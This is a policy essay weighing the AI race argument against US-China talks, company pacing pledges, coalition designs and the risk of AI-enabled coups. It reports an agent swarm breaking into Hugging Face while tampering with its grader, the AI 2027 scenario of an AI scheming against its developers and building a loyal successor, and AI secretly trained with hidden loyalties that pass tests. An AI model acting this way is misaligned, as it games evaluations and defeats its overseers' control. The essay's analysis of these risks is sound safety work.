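The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, writes detailed scenarios of the future of AI. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040*, which recommends a scenario called "Plan A". In this scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments act to delay it until 2040. *AI 2040* calls Plan A "the least bad plan we currently know of".

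According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they assume that people will eventually build superintelligence, and they want the world to be ready. Semafor describes the proposal as a temporary pause in frontier research, during which the industry could develop safeguards. MIRI's draft sets no end date and would lift its limits only when the dangers had passed.

Plan A would last long enough to need restrictions on algorithms too. If the operations needed to train a model fell by a factor of three each year, after ten years one chip could do the work of 59,000. The plan therefore limits dangerous algorithmic research, but these limits would be as hard to verify as those in MIRI's draft.

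But the plan would leave the chip industry in place, which would make a secret breach less rewarding. A secret site with 100,000 chips would be small beside the declared data centres of both countries, so it would give its owner little advantage. If governments had scrapped most of the world's chips, an open breach would be slower, but the same secret site might put its owner far ahead.

### What the two governments have discussed

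American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. On November 16 of that year, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country had to give up anything it was known to want, and they did not agree on a way to verify compliance.

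President Trump met Xi in South Korea on October 30, 2025. The results listed in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) concern trade, including Chinese promises on fentanyl ingredients and rare earths. AI got more attention when Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. Fudan University (2026) credited that visit with bringing AI into a "more pragmatic framework" between the two countries. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* was less certain about what the new channels for talks would achieve.

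The talks became more specific in September. Early that month Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side, said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, according to Gonzalez (2026) in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*. On September 20 he proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each country warn the other of serious AI incidents. The two sides did not discuss American controls on chip exports, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

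Xi then made a state visit to Washington, which ended on September 25. The two governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI in general, and it announced that both sides would use it. China's announcement of the agreement, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), refers only to "artificial intelligence". The name therefore doesn't show that the two governments are discussing superintelligence in Aschenbrenner's sense.

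Some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has said which incidents would count. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that the two governments had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. The channel could still prevent a disaster if, for example, one country's AI system attacked the other's networks without orders. But it could not verify anything, because each side would report only what it chose to.

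In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the US government tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

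Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump told NBC that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he said he would not allow strong regulation meant to suppress AI.

According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent announced a further understanding the next day, in which both leaders accepted that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This goes beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Compliance would also be very hard to verify, because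 an inspector cannot tell from the outside whether an officer considered an AI system's recommendation or merely approved it.

That autumn the heads of several American AI companies called for slower development. Chinese leaders' public statements around the Washington summit were about controlling AI and did not address speed. At the White House, Xi repeated his July message that AI should always be "under human control" (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026). In its account of the talks, China proposed joint work against misuse, according to Stan (2026) in *‘Always under human control’*. Three days after the visit, Beijing called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). The American side has not offered to slow down either, and *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race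 with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no such commitment.

China has reason to be cautious about a mutual pause, because it would leave the United States ahead, and American companies would have proposed it just as Chinese models were catching up.

### Is a treaty "fanciful"?

Two and a half years of contact between the two countries have produced no inspections and no limits on training, chips or research, so Aschenbrenner's scepticism about an agreement has held up well as a forecast. On his timetable AGI could arrive in 2027, and negotiators would have to move far faster than they have to reach an agreement before then.

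His reason for it, the temptation to cheat, is still untested, because neither government has publicly proposed limits that the other could break, so there is nothing yet to verify. Bessent's remarks suggest a simpler explanation, that American officials want to stay ahead. He told CNBC after the Shenzhen meeting that a continued American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

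The talks might also be the early stage of a serious negotiation. MIRI's own plan begins with transparency and confidence-building, and governments that share testing methods would at least learn what the other side considers dangerous. An exchange of chip counts would be a much stronger sign of serious negotiation, because a treaty would require one and neither side would readily disclose its count. Such an exchange will be difficult while Washington keeps chip controls out of the talks. Beijing's reluctance to buy American chips also weakens Belfield's idea of offering access to advanced chips in return for inspections. Bessent reported few Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200.

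A treaty could fairly be called "fanciful" if the two countries signed it in the middle of an intelligence explosion, when models could already do AI research and neither country had a reliable count of the other's chips. The word is too strong for a low limit on training that they agreed on earlier, while a dangerous training run still needed thousands of chips. Such a limit would give the two countries more time, but inspectors might become unable to enforce it within a few years unless the countries could also restrain research.

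## Would the leading side use its lead to make AI safer?

Without a treaty, the race argument depends on the winner being careful. Aschenbrenner expects that a country far enough ahead would give up part of its lead for safety. By early December 2026, the heads of several American AI companies had publicly agreed that they should slow down, but most of the delays they had announced were weeks long, and no federal law required them to delay.

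A developer can use its lead to pause for safety, for example by delaying a training run until it has finished testing its last model. Or it can slow down by moving some of its compute from capability research, which makes models more powerful, to safety research. Either way, its rival will probably catch up a little.

Aschenbrenner calls this "cashing in" part of the lead. He thinks the United States could do this with a two-year lead but not a two-month one. With only two months, it would rush through its own intelligence explosion for fear of China's. If the labs' secrets had leaked, several smaller hostile states might also be close behind. Situational Awareness says a narrow win in those conditions would probably be a "pyrrhic victory".

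### How much delay the current lead would buy

Estimates from mid-2026 put the best Chinese models about three to eight months behind the best public American ones. Suppose the true gap is six months. A government planning a pause would have to allow for uncertainty, and might subtract two months because Chinese labs may have better models than they have released, and another two because spies may have copied some recent methods. That would leave two months for safety work.

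| Lead at the start | Allowance for uncertainty | Allowance for theft | Delay that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 months | 2 months | None |
| 6 months | 2 months | 2 months | 2 months |
| 12 months (a generous estimate, counting unreleased American models) | 2 months | 2 months | 8 months |
| 24 months (Aschenbrenner's goal) | 2 months | 2 months | 20 months |

The allowances are illustrative, but Aschenbrenner's six-month pause fits only in the last two rows. No allowance would cover the theft of a finished model's weights, which could eliminate the whole lead at once.

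The leading side may lose less of its lead by moving compute to safety than by stopping development. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that having about nine times as much AI compute as China matters more for the US than its research lead of a few months. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their AI were equally capable. On those figures, research speed rises with roughly the square root of compute, so a lab that moved half its compute to safety would keep about 70 percent of its speed.

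If the two countries would otherwise advance at the same pace, doing this for ten months would shorten the American lab's lead by three months. Stopping completely for three months would shorten it by the same amount, but would give safety researchers only three months' worth of the lab's full compute instead of five. If Parrack's figure of 1.9 is right, the American lab would still advance about a third faster than its rival while doing this, and its lead would grow.

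That last conclusion is doubtful. Chinese labs narrowed the gap in 2026 with much less compute, so either the American speed advantage is smaller than Parrack thinks or Chinese labs have been making up for it by learning from American models. Four Chinese labs could also pool their chips and outmatch an American lab that has 3.5 times the compute of each. Parrack discusses that possibility, and warns that the American lead is "functionally illusory" if China can copy it overnight. Slowing down would at least give American labs time to improve their security.

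### Racing to the precipice

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled how competition affects caution. Each team in their model has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team whose skill minus safety is highest builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended, so a winner that chose 0.7 runs a 30 percent risk of a disaster that ruins everyone.

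The model also includes enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds losing to another. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. With an enmity of 1, a team would consider a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's skill, and let the leader be ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake only by choosing a level just below s − d. Winning that way is worth about s − d to it, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). It will try to overtake if

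s − d > s(1 − e), which is the same as s > d / e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of d / e, the highest at which its rival won't try to overtake it, and the chance of disaster is 1 − d / e. If its lead is larger than e, the leader chooses a safety level of 1, and the chance of disaster is zero.

| Lead in skill | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
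| 0.25 | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

This supports Aschenbrenner's view that a longer lead makes room for caution. But only the trailing team's enmity matters in the formula, because only that team is deciding whether to skimp on safety to overtake. The United States could therefore take more precautions with the same lead if Beijing were less afraid of an American victory, and halving that fear would have the same effect as doubling the lead.

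Knowing the rival's position can make disaster more likely. Suppose neither team knows its own skill or the other's, and each skill level between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A little more safety makes a win more valuable but loses the team some close contests. Balancing these effects, both teams choose a safety level of 1 / (2e), where e is enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, each chooses 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If both teams instead know both skill levels, the average chance of disaster rises to 67 percent. With an enmity of 0.5, it rises from zero to 42 percent.

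A team that doesn't know how close its rivals are has less reason to cut safety, because the loss of safety is certain and the team may gain nothing if it is already far ahead or far behind. Once two teams know that they are close, a small cut in safety decides who wins, so each has a reason to undercut the other. A team that learns it has a very large lead has less reason to cut safety, because it can win without doing so. Accurate estimates of China's lag would therefore make American labs more careful if the lag were two years, and could make them less careful if it were three months.

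The model is weaker evidence about whether a real leader would be careful. Its leader gains nothing by winning sooner or by a wider margin, so it uses its whole lead for safety. A company that earns more from an early release, or a government that wants a military advantage, might not use its whole lead this way.

### One country, several companies

Armstrong and his co-authors also found that adding teams can increase the danger. If skill is again spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two teams is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. With an enmity of 1 and full information, going from two teams to five raises the average chance of disaster from 67 to 83 percent.

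The American lead over China belongs to whichever company has the best model. If that company is six months ahead of the best Chinese lab and one month ahead of its nearest American competitor, it can stop for a month before another American company passes it. It can use the other five months only if all the leading American companies slow down together, and competition law makes that risky to arrange without the government's help.

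The AI Futures Project's staff sort strategies by who is willing to act and how much time they have. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the project's blog, describes four:

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Where the time comes from | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The American and Chinese governments | An agreement that slows both countries | Verify each other's compliance and develop AI slowly |
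| B | The American government, without a strong agreement | An American lead of at least a year | Build up the lead, then "burn" it on automated alignment research, and sabotage projects that will not cooperate, such as Chinese ones |
| C | A leading company with some concern about alignment | Whatever lead the company can build | Gather compute to get ahead, then spend the time on alignment |
| D | A handful of employees | None | Work on the risks while their companies race |

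Plan B is the closest to Aschenbrenner's plan, and by most estimates the United States does not have the year's lead that the plan needs. Marsh worries more about how a race under Plan B would end. The United States might try to impose its will on China, or hand control to AI systems before it could trust them. China might expect either and escalate, possibly to a world war. The two countries could still make a deal, but it would be harder to verify after rivals had spent years producing chips. Marsh thinks that Plan A would at least halve the risk of a takeover, whether by AI or by a few people, compared with Plan B. Marsh gives no calculation for these judgements. When the post appeared, Marsh considered Plans C and D the most likely and Plan A the least.

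The project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027* (April 2025), describes this choice and has two endings. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, is only about two months ahead of its Chinese rival when its researchers find signs that their best AI is working against them. A committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using the AI.

In the "race" ending, the committee carries on after superficial fixes. The AI designs a successor loyal to itself, and in 2030 that successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts the AI, brings in outside researchers and builds a replacement whose reasoning people can follow. The president also forces other American companies to give most of their compute to OpenBrain. The United States stays ahead, and a very small group ends up with enormous power.

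Both endings are illustrations, since the writers decided what happens in each. The slowdown succeeds with a two-month lead because the alignment research works within months and the government gives OpenBrain its competitors' chips. If the research had taken a year, the same decision could have let China take the lead. The story illustrates the point about companies well, because OpenBrain can slow down safely only after its American competitors have stopped racing it.

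### What the companies proposed in 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The request was unusual because their employers were racing one another, but the letter did not commit any company to slowing down.

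Two months later Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind about the pace of AI. The first was that, since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of the next generation of AI. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to tamper with the program that was grading the agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

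His plan had three steps. First, AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent that they could verify compliance.

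Amodei also answered an old objection to slowing down, that nobody knew what to do with the extra time. He thinks this was a good objection in 2023, when studying models for signs of deception was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Models have since become capable enough to misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

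American companies did not slow down in May 2024, when their lead over China was 14 months by Epoch AI's measure. If Amodei is right that a lead does more for safety when the models are close to being dangerous, this falls well short of proving that no lead will ever be long enough for them to slow down. Unfortunately, the lead had shrunk by the time the models got that close.

The September essay limits any slowdown to the size of that lead because, as Bauschard (2026) summarises it in *The Race to What?*, projects associated with the CCP could pull ahead if the democracies slowed down by more. Amodei writes that a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger" because those projects would take risks with alignment, and China could dominate democracies militarily even if it avoided those risks. Bauschard objects that a country can lead in one ability and trail in another. This is a real problem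 for a rule that depends on a single number, since Kimi K3 was close to the American models in web design but far behind in hacking.

Amodei's rule also means that the lead alone cannot provide the year or two he wants, so he would lengthen it by keeping chips from China. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. In a separate pair of Anthropic scenarios for 2028, the democracies' lead depends on similar controls, on stopping Chinese labs from distilling American models, and on faster adoption of AI in democracies. Beijing rejected the September plan, which made the third step harder.

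Other companies reacted more warmly. By that evening the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, had publicly opposed slowing down.

### What they did

On November 30, Amodei outlined a law in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He proposes risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a way to pace the frontier in general. To pace the frontier, he now prefers holding back models that pass a capability threshold without matching safeguards (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). The government could also block a training run inside a company, well before it had a product to release. Amodei still rejects a pause, partly because "we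 must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

The speed limit would require a company to wait after training a new frontier model before using it to improve future ones. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic adopted 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), which attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said the delay had helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

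The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks 14 days is hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Anthropic's models would follow once AI began to improve itself.

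Six waits of 14 days add up to just under three months, while six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months, which is longer than most estimates of the American lead. A company would lose less time than these totals suggest, because it could keep using its older models for research while it waited. But if China did not wait too, the longer waits could still break Amodei's own rule about China. The shorter waits would fit within a six-month lead, but 14 days may not be enough to find a serious flaw.

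Anthropic was also speeding up. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that METR, the nonprofit whose evaluators work inside the company, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as the year before with help from AI. If a company working twice as fast stopped completely for six weeks, it would still get about 77 percent more done in a year than it used to.

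The day Amodei's second essay came out, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September. Its leaders called for shared limits on the capability of superintelligence, which developers would raise only as they proved that their safeguards worked. Parekh notes that they specified no waiting period and no role for government. So two of the leading companies have shown that they will temporarily delay or pause training, but neither has given up much of its lead.

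### The administration's objection

The Trump administration took office promising to speed AI up. Rendall and colleagues quote its determination to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" and the president's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Trump described the September call to slow down as a conspiracy that benefits China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). Axios reported in December that his adviser David Sacks had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) found that the proposals had been received coldly outside Anthropic.

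The charge of regulatory capture has some merit. Anthropic had just sold shares to the public, and a large company can afford evaluators and risk assessments more easily than a start-up can. The charge is less convincing for the waiting period, because that rule would hold back whichever company had just trained the best model, and in November that was arguably Anthropic.

The objection about China is stronger, because a long pause by American companies alone could let China pass them if the lead is only a few months. Amodei concedes this in his rule. The objection is weaker against a two-week wait, or against rules that mostly improve security, since stolen models would help China more than a short delay would.

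The administration has also interfered with the companies when it saw a threat to national security. According to Parekh, its June 2026 restrictions kept Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days. It then restricted access to OpenAI's. The companies lost sales, but they could still use the models to build better ones. In the autumn, the heads of the AI companies signed a White House accord that, according to Amodei, recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and are preparing a broad AI bill, but it would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

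The United States has never had a two-year lead in the middle of an intelligence explosion, so Aschenbrenner could fairly say that none of this tests his prediction. A government with such a lead would also have less to fear from a pause. But the officials who would have to order a pause have so far treated the lead as something to protect, and they could always argue that China might be closer than it looked. The fear of China that is supposed to justify building a two-year lead would also make it politically hard to give up any of that lead for a pause.

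## Who would belong to the coalition, and would its victory protect democracy?

Aschenbrenner wants the US government to take charge of building superintelligence. A small group of democratic allies would help, and a larger group of countries would share the civilian benefits. The allies control things the project would struggle without, especially the machines and factories that make advanced chips. But most versions of the plan leave the decisions to the US government. The coalition's victory would therefore protect democracy only if American institutions, or terms the allies had secured early, could restrain the people running the project.

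### The coalition in the essay

In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the leading American labs will merge, more or less voluntarily, into a single national effort. He also expects Congress to approve trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

Aschenbrenner suggests the inner group of allies might have an arrangement like the Quebec Agreement of 1943, a secret pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb. Each country promised not to use the bomb against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. He would include Britain for Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea for their place in the chip supply chain, and NATO members and other democracies for their industrial capacity. He thinks the allies would also provide "helpful checks and balances" on the use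 of superintelligence.

His models for the outer group also come from nuclear policy. Under Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower announced in 1953, the United States helped other countries with civilian nuclear technology. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries gave up nuclear weapons in return for access to that technology, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects them. The coalition would similarly share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, even with dictatorships, and would promise not to use superintelligence to attack members of the outer group. In return, those members would not build their own and would accept limits on technology that also has military uses.

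The history of the Quebec Agreement should worry America's allies. As Belfield points out, Britain and Canada handed over research and scientists to what was really an American project. The agreement was easier to abandon because it was secret, and Congress did not know about it when passing a law in 1946 that ended most sharing of nuclear secrets. In 1948, less than five years after the agreement promised mutual consent, Britain gave up its veto over American use of the bomb. Britain had to build its own bomb, which it first tested in 1952.

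### What each ally has to offer

The United States needs its allies most for chips. American companies such as Nvidia design the best ones, but TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. ASML in the Netherlands builds the most advanced chipmaking machines, and Japanese and South Korean companies are important at other stages of production. Washington has subsidised TSMC to build factories in America, but Belfield notes that the company plans to keep its most advanced production in Taiwan. Britain and Canada could contribute researchers, and they already share intelligence with the United States. Canada, France and the Scandinavian countries have plenty of cheap electricity for data centres.

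Taiwan is the most important of these suppliers and the hardest to include. Aschenbrenner does not list it as a member. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a proposal from the research organisation Forethought, leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later.

If the United States tried to build superintelligence alone, its allies could in theory combine their chips, researchers and power stations in their own project. Belfield considers this a poor second best, and doubts that the allies could credibly threaten to do it, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American protection against China.

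Europe has more freedom but less money. In 2024 the European Commission was reportedly considering proposals, inspired by the particle physics laboratory CERN, to spend €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years. That is €14 billion to €20 billion a year, a small fraction of what Amazon, Microsoft and Google together spent in 2024. *Pax Silica*, an analysis from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, adds that Europe bargains poorly over chips, despite having ASML, because it has no coherent industrial policy for them.

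Withholding ASML's machines would also work slowly, because chipmakers could keep using the machines they already own, at least until those needed parts or servicing. The threat is therefore much stronger several years before superintelligence than in the last few months.

### Two plans for sharing control

Belfield proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and AI companies, which he compares to the programme that developed the F-35 fighter. Allies shared the cost of the F-35, and those that paid more got better access to the technology and contracts. The AI partnership would begin with a pilot project to order next-generation chips in advance and train one frontier model. If that went well, it would build larger clusters and gradually absorb the remaining private and national projects.

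The allies probably wouldn't get a vote. Belfield expects the US government to consult them and then decide for itself. They could still object, or withdraw their money and chips, so Washington would have to keep most of them reasonably content. He also thinks that having to explain decisions to several governments would make reckless ones less likely, and that an American president could hardly plan a surprise attack in secret with so many partners involved.

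Belfield compares his plan with a purely American government project and with private companies. In his judgement, it ranks first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and preventing misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility. Including allies carries a serious security risk, as shown by Klaus Fuchs, a British citizen who was perhaps the most damaging Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project.

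Forethought's plan gives allies more formal power. It follows the example of Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea would found the project and hire one or more companies to do the work. Members would need the project's approval to train a model outside it with more than 1,000 septillion operations. This limit is 1,000 times higher than the one in MIRI's draft treaty.

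The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares, and the other eight founders would hold 15 percent between them. The project would reserve 10 percent for countries that follow its rules, whether or not they join, and sell the remaining 23 percent to new members, including companies. Votes would be proportional to shares, except that companies would have no votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. Major decisions, such as what values to train into the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

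The two-thirds rule may protect the allies less than it seems. If companies bought all of the 23 percent, only 77 percent of the shares would carry votes, and the American 52 percent would hold 67.5 percent of the votes, just over two-thirds. Unless the treaty capped the American share of votes, the allies' real protection would be the rule about founders, which lets any four of them block a major decision.

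| | Aschenbrenner | Belfield | Forethought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner members | The US, Britain, Japan, South Korea, NATO and other democracies | Similar, plus Taiwan and leading companies | The US and eight other founders |
| Who decides | An American chain of command, with unspecified allied checks | The US, after consulting the others | The US on most questions, six of nine founders on major ones |
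| Where the computing clusters are | In the US | In the US | Half in the US, half in other founding countries |
| What allies can do if Washington ignores them | Refuse consent to military use, if the Quebec model holds | Object or withdraw | Block major decisions, switch off data centres, refuse to unlock the model |

Forethought also proposes physical means of enforcing the founders' veto. Leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the project's data centres. The project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use a model until six of the nine agreed. Forethought adds that engineers may not be able to make this work. The safeguards would be weakest after the founders had unlocked a model, when American officials might copy it from machines in the United States or disconnect the kill switches.

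Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) defends these limited powers on the grounds that influence over a few decisions brings most of the benefits of an international project without much of the bureaucracy. Forethought also argues that few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so a group of them is safer than one. If each of the nine leaders had an independent 10 percent chance of wanting to be a dictator, the chance that at least five of them did would be less than one in a thousand. But the risk is still 10 percent for any decision the United States can make alone.

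Most of humanity would have no such protection. The nine founders have about 9 percent of the world's population. Under Forethought's formula, India would get roughly 1 percent of the shares from the reserved pool. Forethought concedes that its founding group is unjust to most people, but thinks it may be the only feasible alternative to control by one country. It also thinks that after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice. In that case, even a democratic coalition would rule billions of people who never voted for it.

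### Pax Silica

The nearest thing to Aschenbrenner's coalition is Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure the supply of minerals, energy, chips and other inputs for AI. It began in December 2025 with the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, and had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF. The EU joined in June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

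Pax Silica is not a coalition of democracies. Its signatories include Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, both ruled by monarchs (Hudson Institute, 2026), and Kazakhstan, which has never had a free national election, signed in June. The first sentence of the *Pax Silica Declaration* commits signatories to prosperity, technological progress and economic security, which a monarchy can support as easily as a democracy. Taiwan and Canada, two of the allies with the most to offer an AI project, were only observers.

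These choices make sense for a supply chain, because minerals and cheap energy are useful whoever governs the country they come from. Qatar and the Emirates could easily fit in the outer group of Aschenbrenner's scheme. But Gulf governments also hope to host the most powerful computing clusters, which is riskier because a ruler could seize the machines. Aschenbrenner had warned against building such clusters in dictatorships for that reason. Pax Silica members Singapore and Kazakhstan have also not clearly chosen a side, since they belong to China's counterpart, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

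In November 2026 the initiative became a little more like Aschenbrenner's inner group when ten countries signed a further agreement in San Francisco (Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). They promised to do more to protect AI technology that would give an adversary a significant military or intelligence advantage if stolen, according to the Korean news site iNews24 (2026). The ten included Qatar and the Emirates, and Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden planned to sign the following week.

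Aschenbrenner would approve of the emphasis on theft. But these announcements give the partners no joint training project, no share in the best American models and no vote on how Washington uses them. The partners can still refuse particular demands. In May 2026 Joshua Bingcang, the head of a Philippine development agency, said the United States had asked for American law to apply in a planned Pax Silica industrial zone and for diplomatic immunity for its personnel there, and that the Philippines had refused. Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads Pax Silica, denied seeking immunity.

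MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reported in June that nearly three dozen countries had committed themselves, in a related statement, to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. That suggests less caution than the race argument promises. The members could still agree on safety rules for superintelligence later, but they would have to negotiate them from scratch.

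### Control abroad and control at home

Aschenbrenner fears a Chinese victory largely because nobody could overthrow a dictator who had superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman apply similar reasoning to the United States. If a system could defeat any foreign army, the people controlling it would also have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country. They might be the executives of one company, the head of a government project or part of the security services. A coup would be far more likely to succeed, and democracy would depend on the goodwill and competence of a few people.

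Katzke and Futerman think that racing makes this worse, because a government in a hurry would build superintelligence in secret and without public input. They argue that a system compatible with democracy would have to follow moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' orders, much as a soldier should refuse an illegal order. Engineers can't settle those principles alone, and a race leaves little time for anyone else to help. If no limits on such power could work, the best remaining hope would be "enlightened despotism", not the democracy that the race was meant to defend.

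Military power abroad does not automatically bring power at home. American presidents have controlled enough nuclear weapons to destroy any country on earth, but could not use them to arrest judges or run a tax office. Superintelligence, by contrast, could do the work of soldiers, police and officials. The danger at home therefore depends less on the disputed claim about nuclear deterrence. An AI that could never disarm China might still replace enough people to keep an American president in office illegally.

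Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought examined this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed many others to help them, or at least to stand aside. The three researchers describe how AI could remove that need:

- *Open loyalty to one person.* A head of state could insist that military and government AI systems obey him personally. They would then carry out orders that human soldiers and officials might refuse.
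- *Secret loyalty.* A company executive, an employee or a foreign spy could train a hidden allegiance into a system that behaves normally in tests. If that system helped to build its successors, it could pass the allegiance on, and the armed forces might eventually adopt AI that answers to somebody else.
- *Exclusive access.* A small group could keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan a coup, find weaknesses in military networks or develop new weapons, while everyone who might resist had weaker systems.

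Under Aschenbrenner's project, the government could screen and supervise employees more closely than a start-up does, which should make it harder for one engineer to plant a secret loyalty. But merging the labs would concentrate the best AI in one organisation, and secrecy would leave fewer outsiders able to notice what its leaders were doing. The merger could therefore make a coup easier, even though it would help with loss of control by letting American developers slow down together without fear of being overtaken by one another.

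### The constitutional reply

Aschenbrenner takes the danger of a coup seriously, but he thinks private companies are the greater threat. In *The Project*, he writes that the head of a lab with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the US government, and he compares leaving superintelligence in private hands to giving Elon Musk the nuclear arsenal. He notes that the American military could already seize power, but that laws, courts, elections and officers willing to refuse illegal orders have helped prevent this for more than two centuries. The special governance arrangements of AI labs, he writes, "collapsed the first time they were tested". He presumably means OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

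He is right that a company's board is a weak check on such power. Voters cannot remove a chief executive, and the public would not accept a private nuclear arsenal just because its owner promised to use it responsibly.

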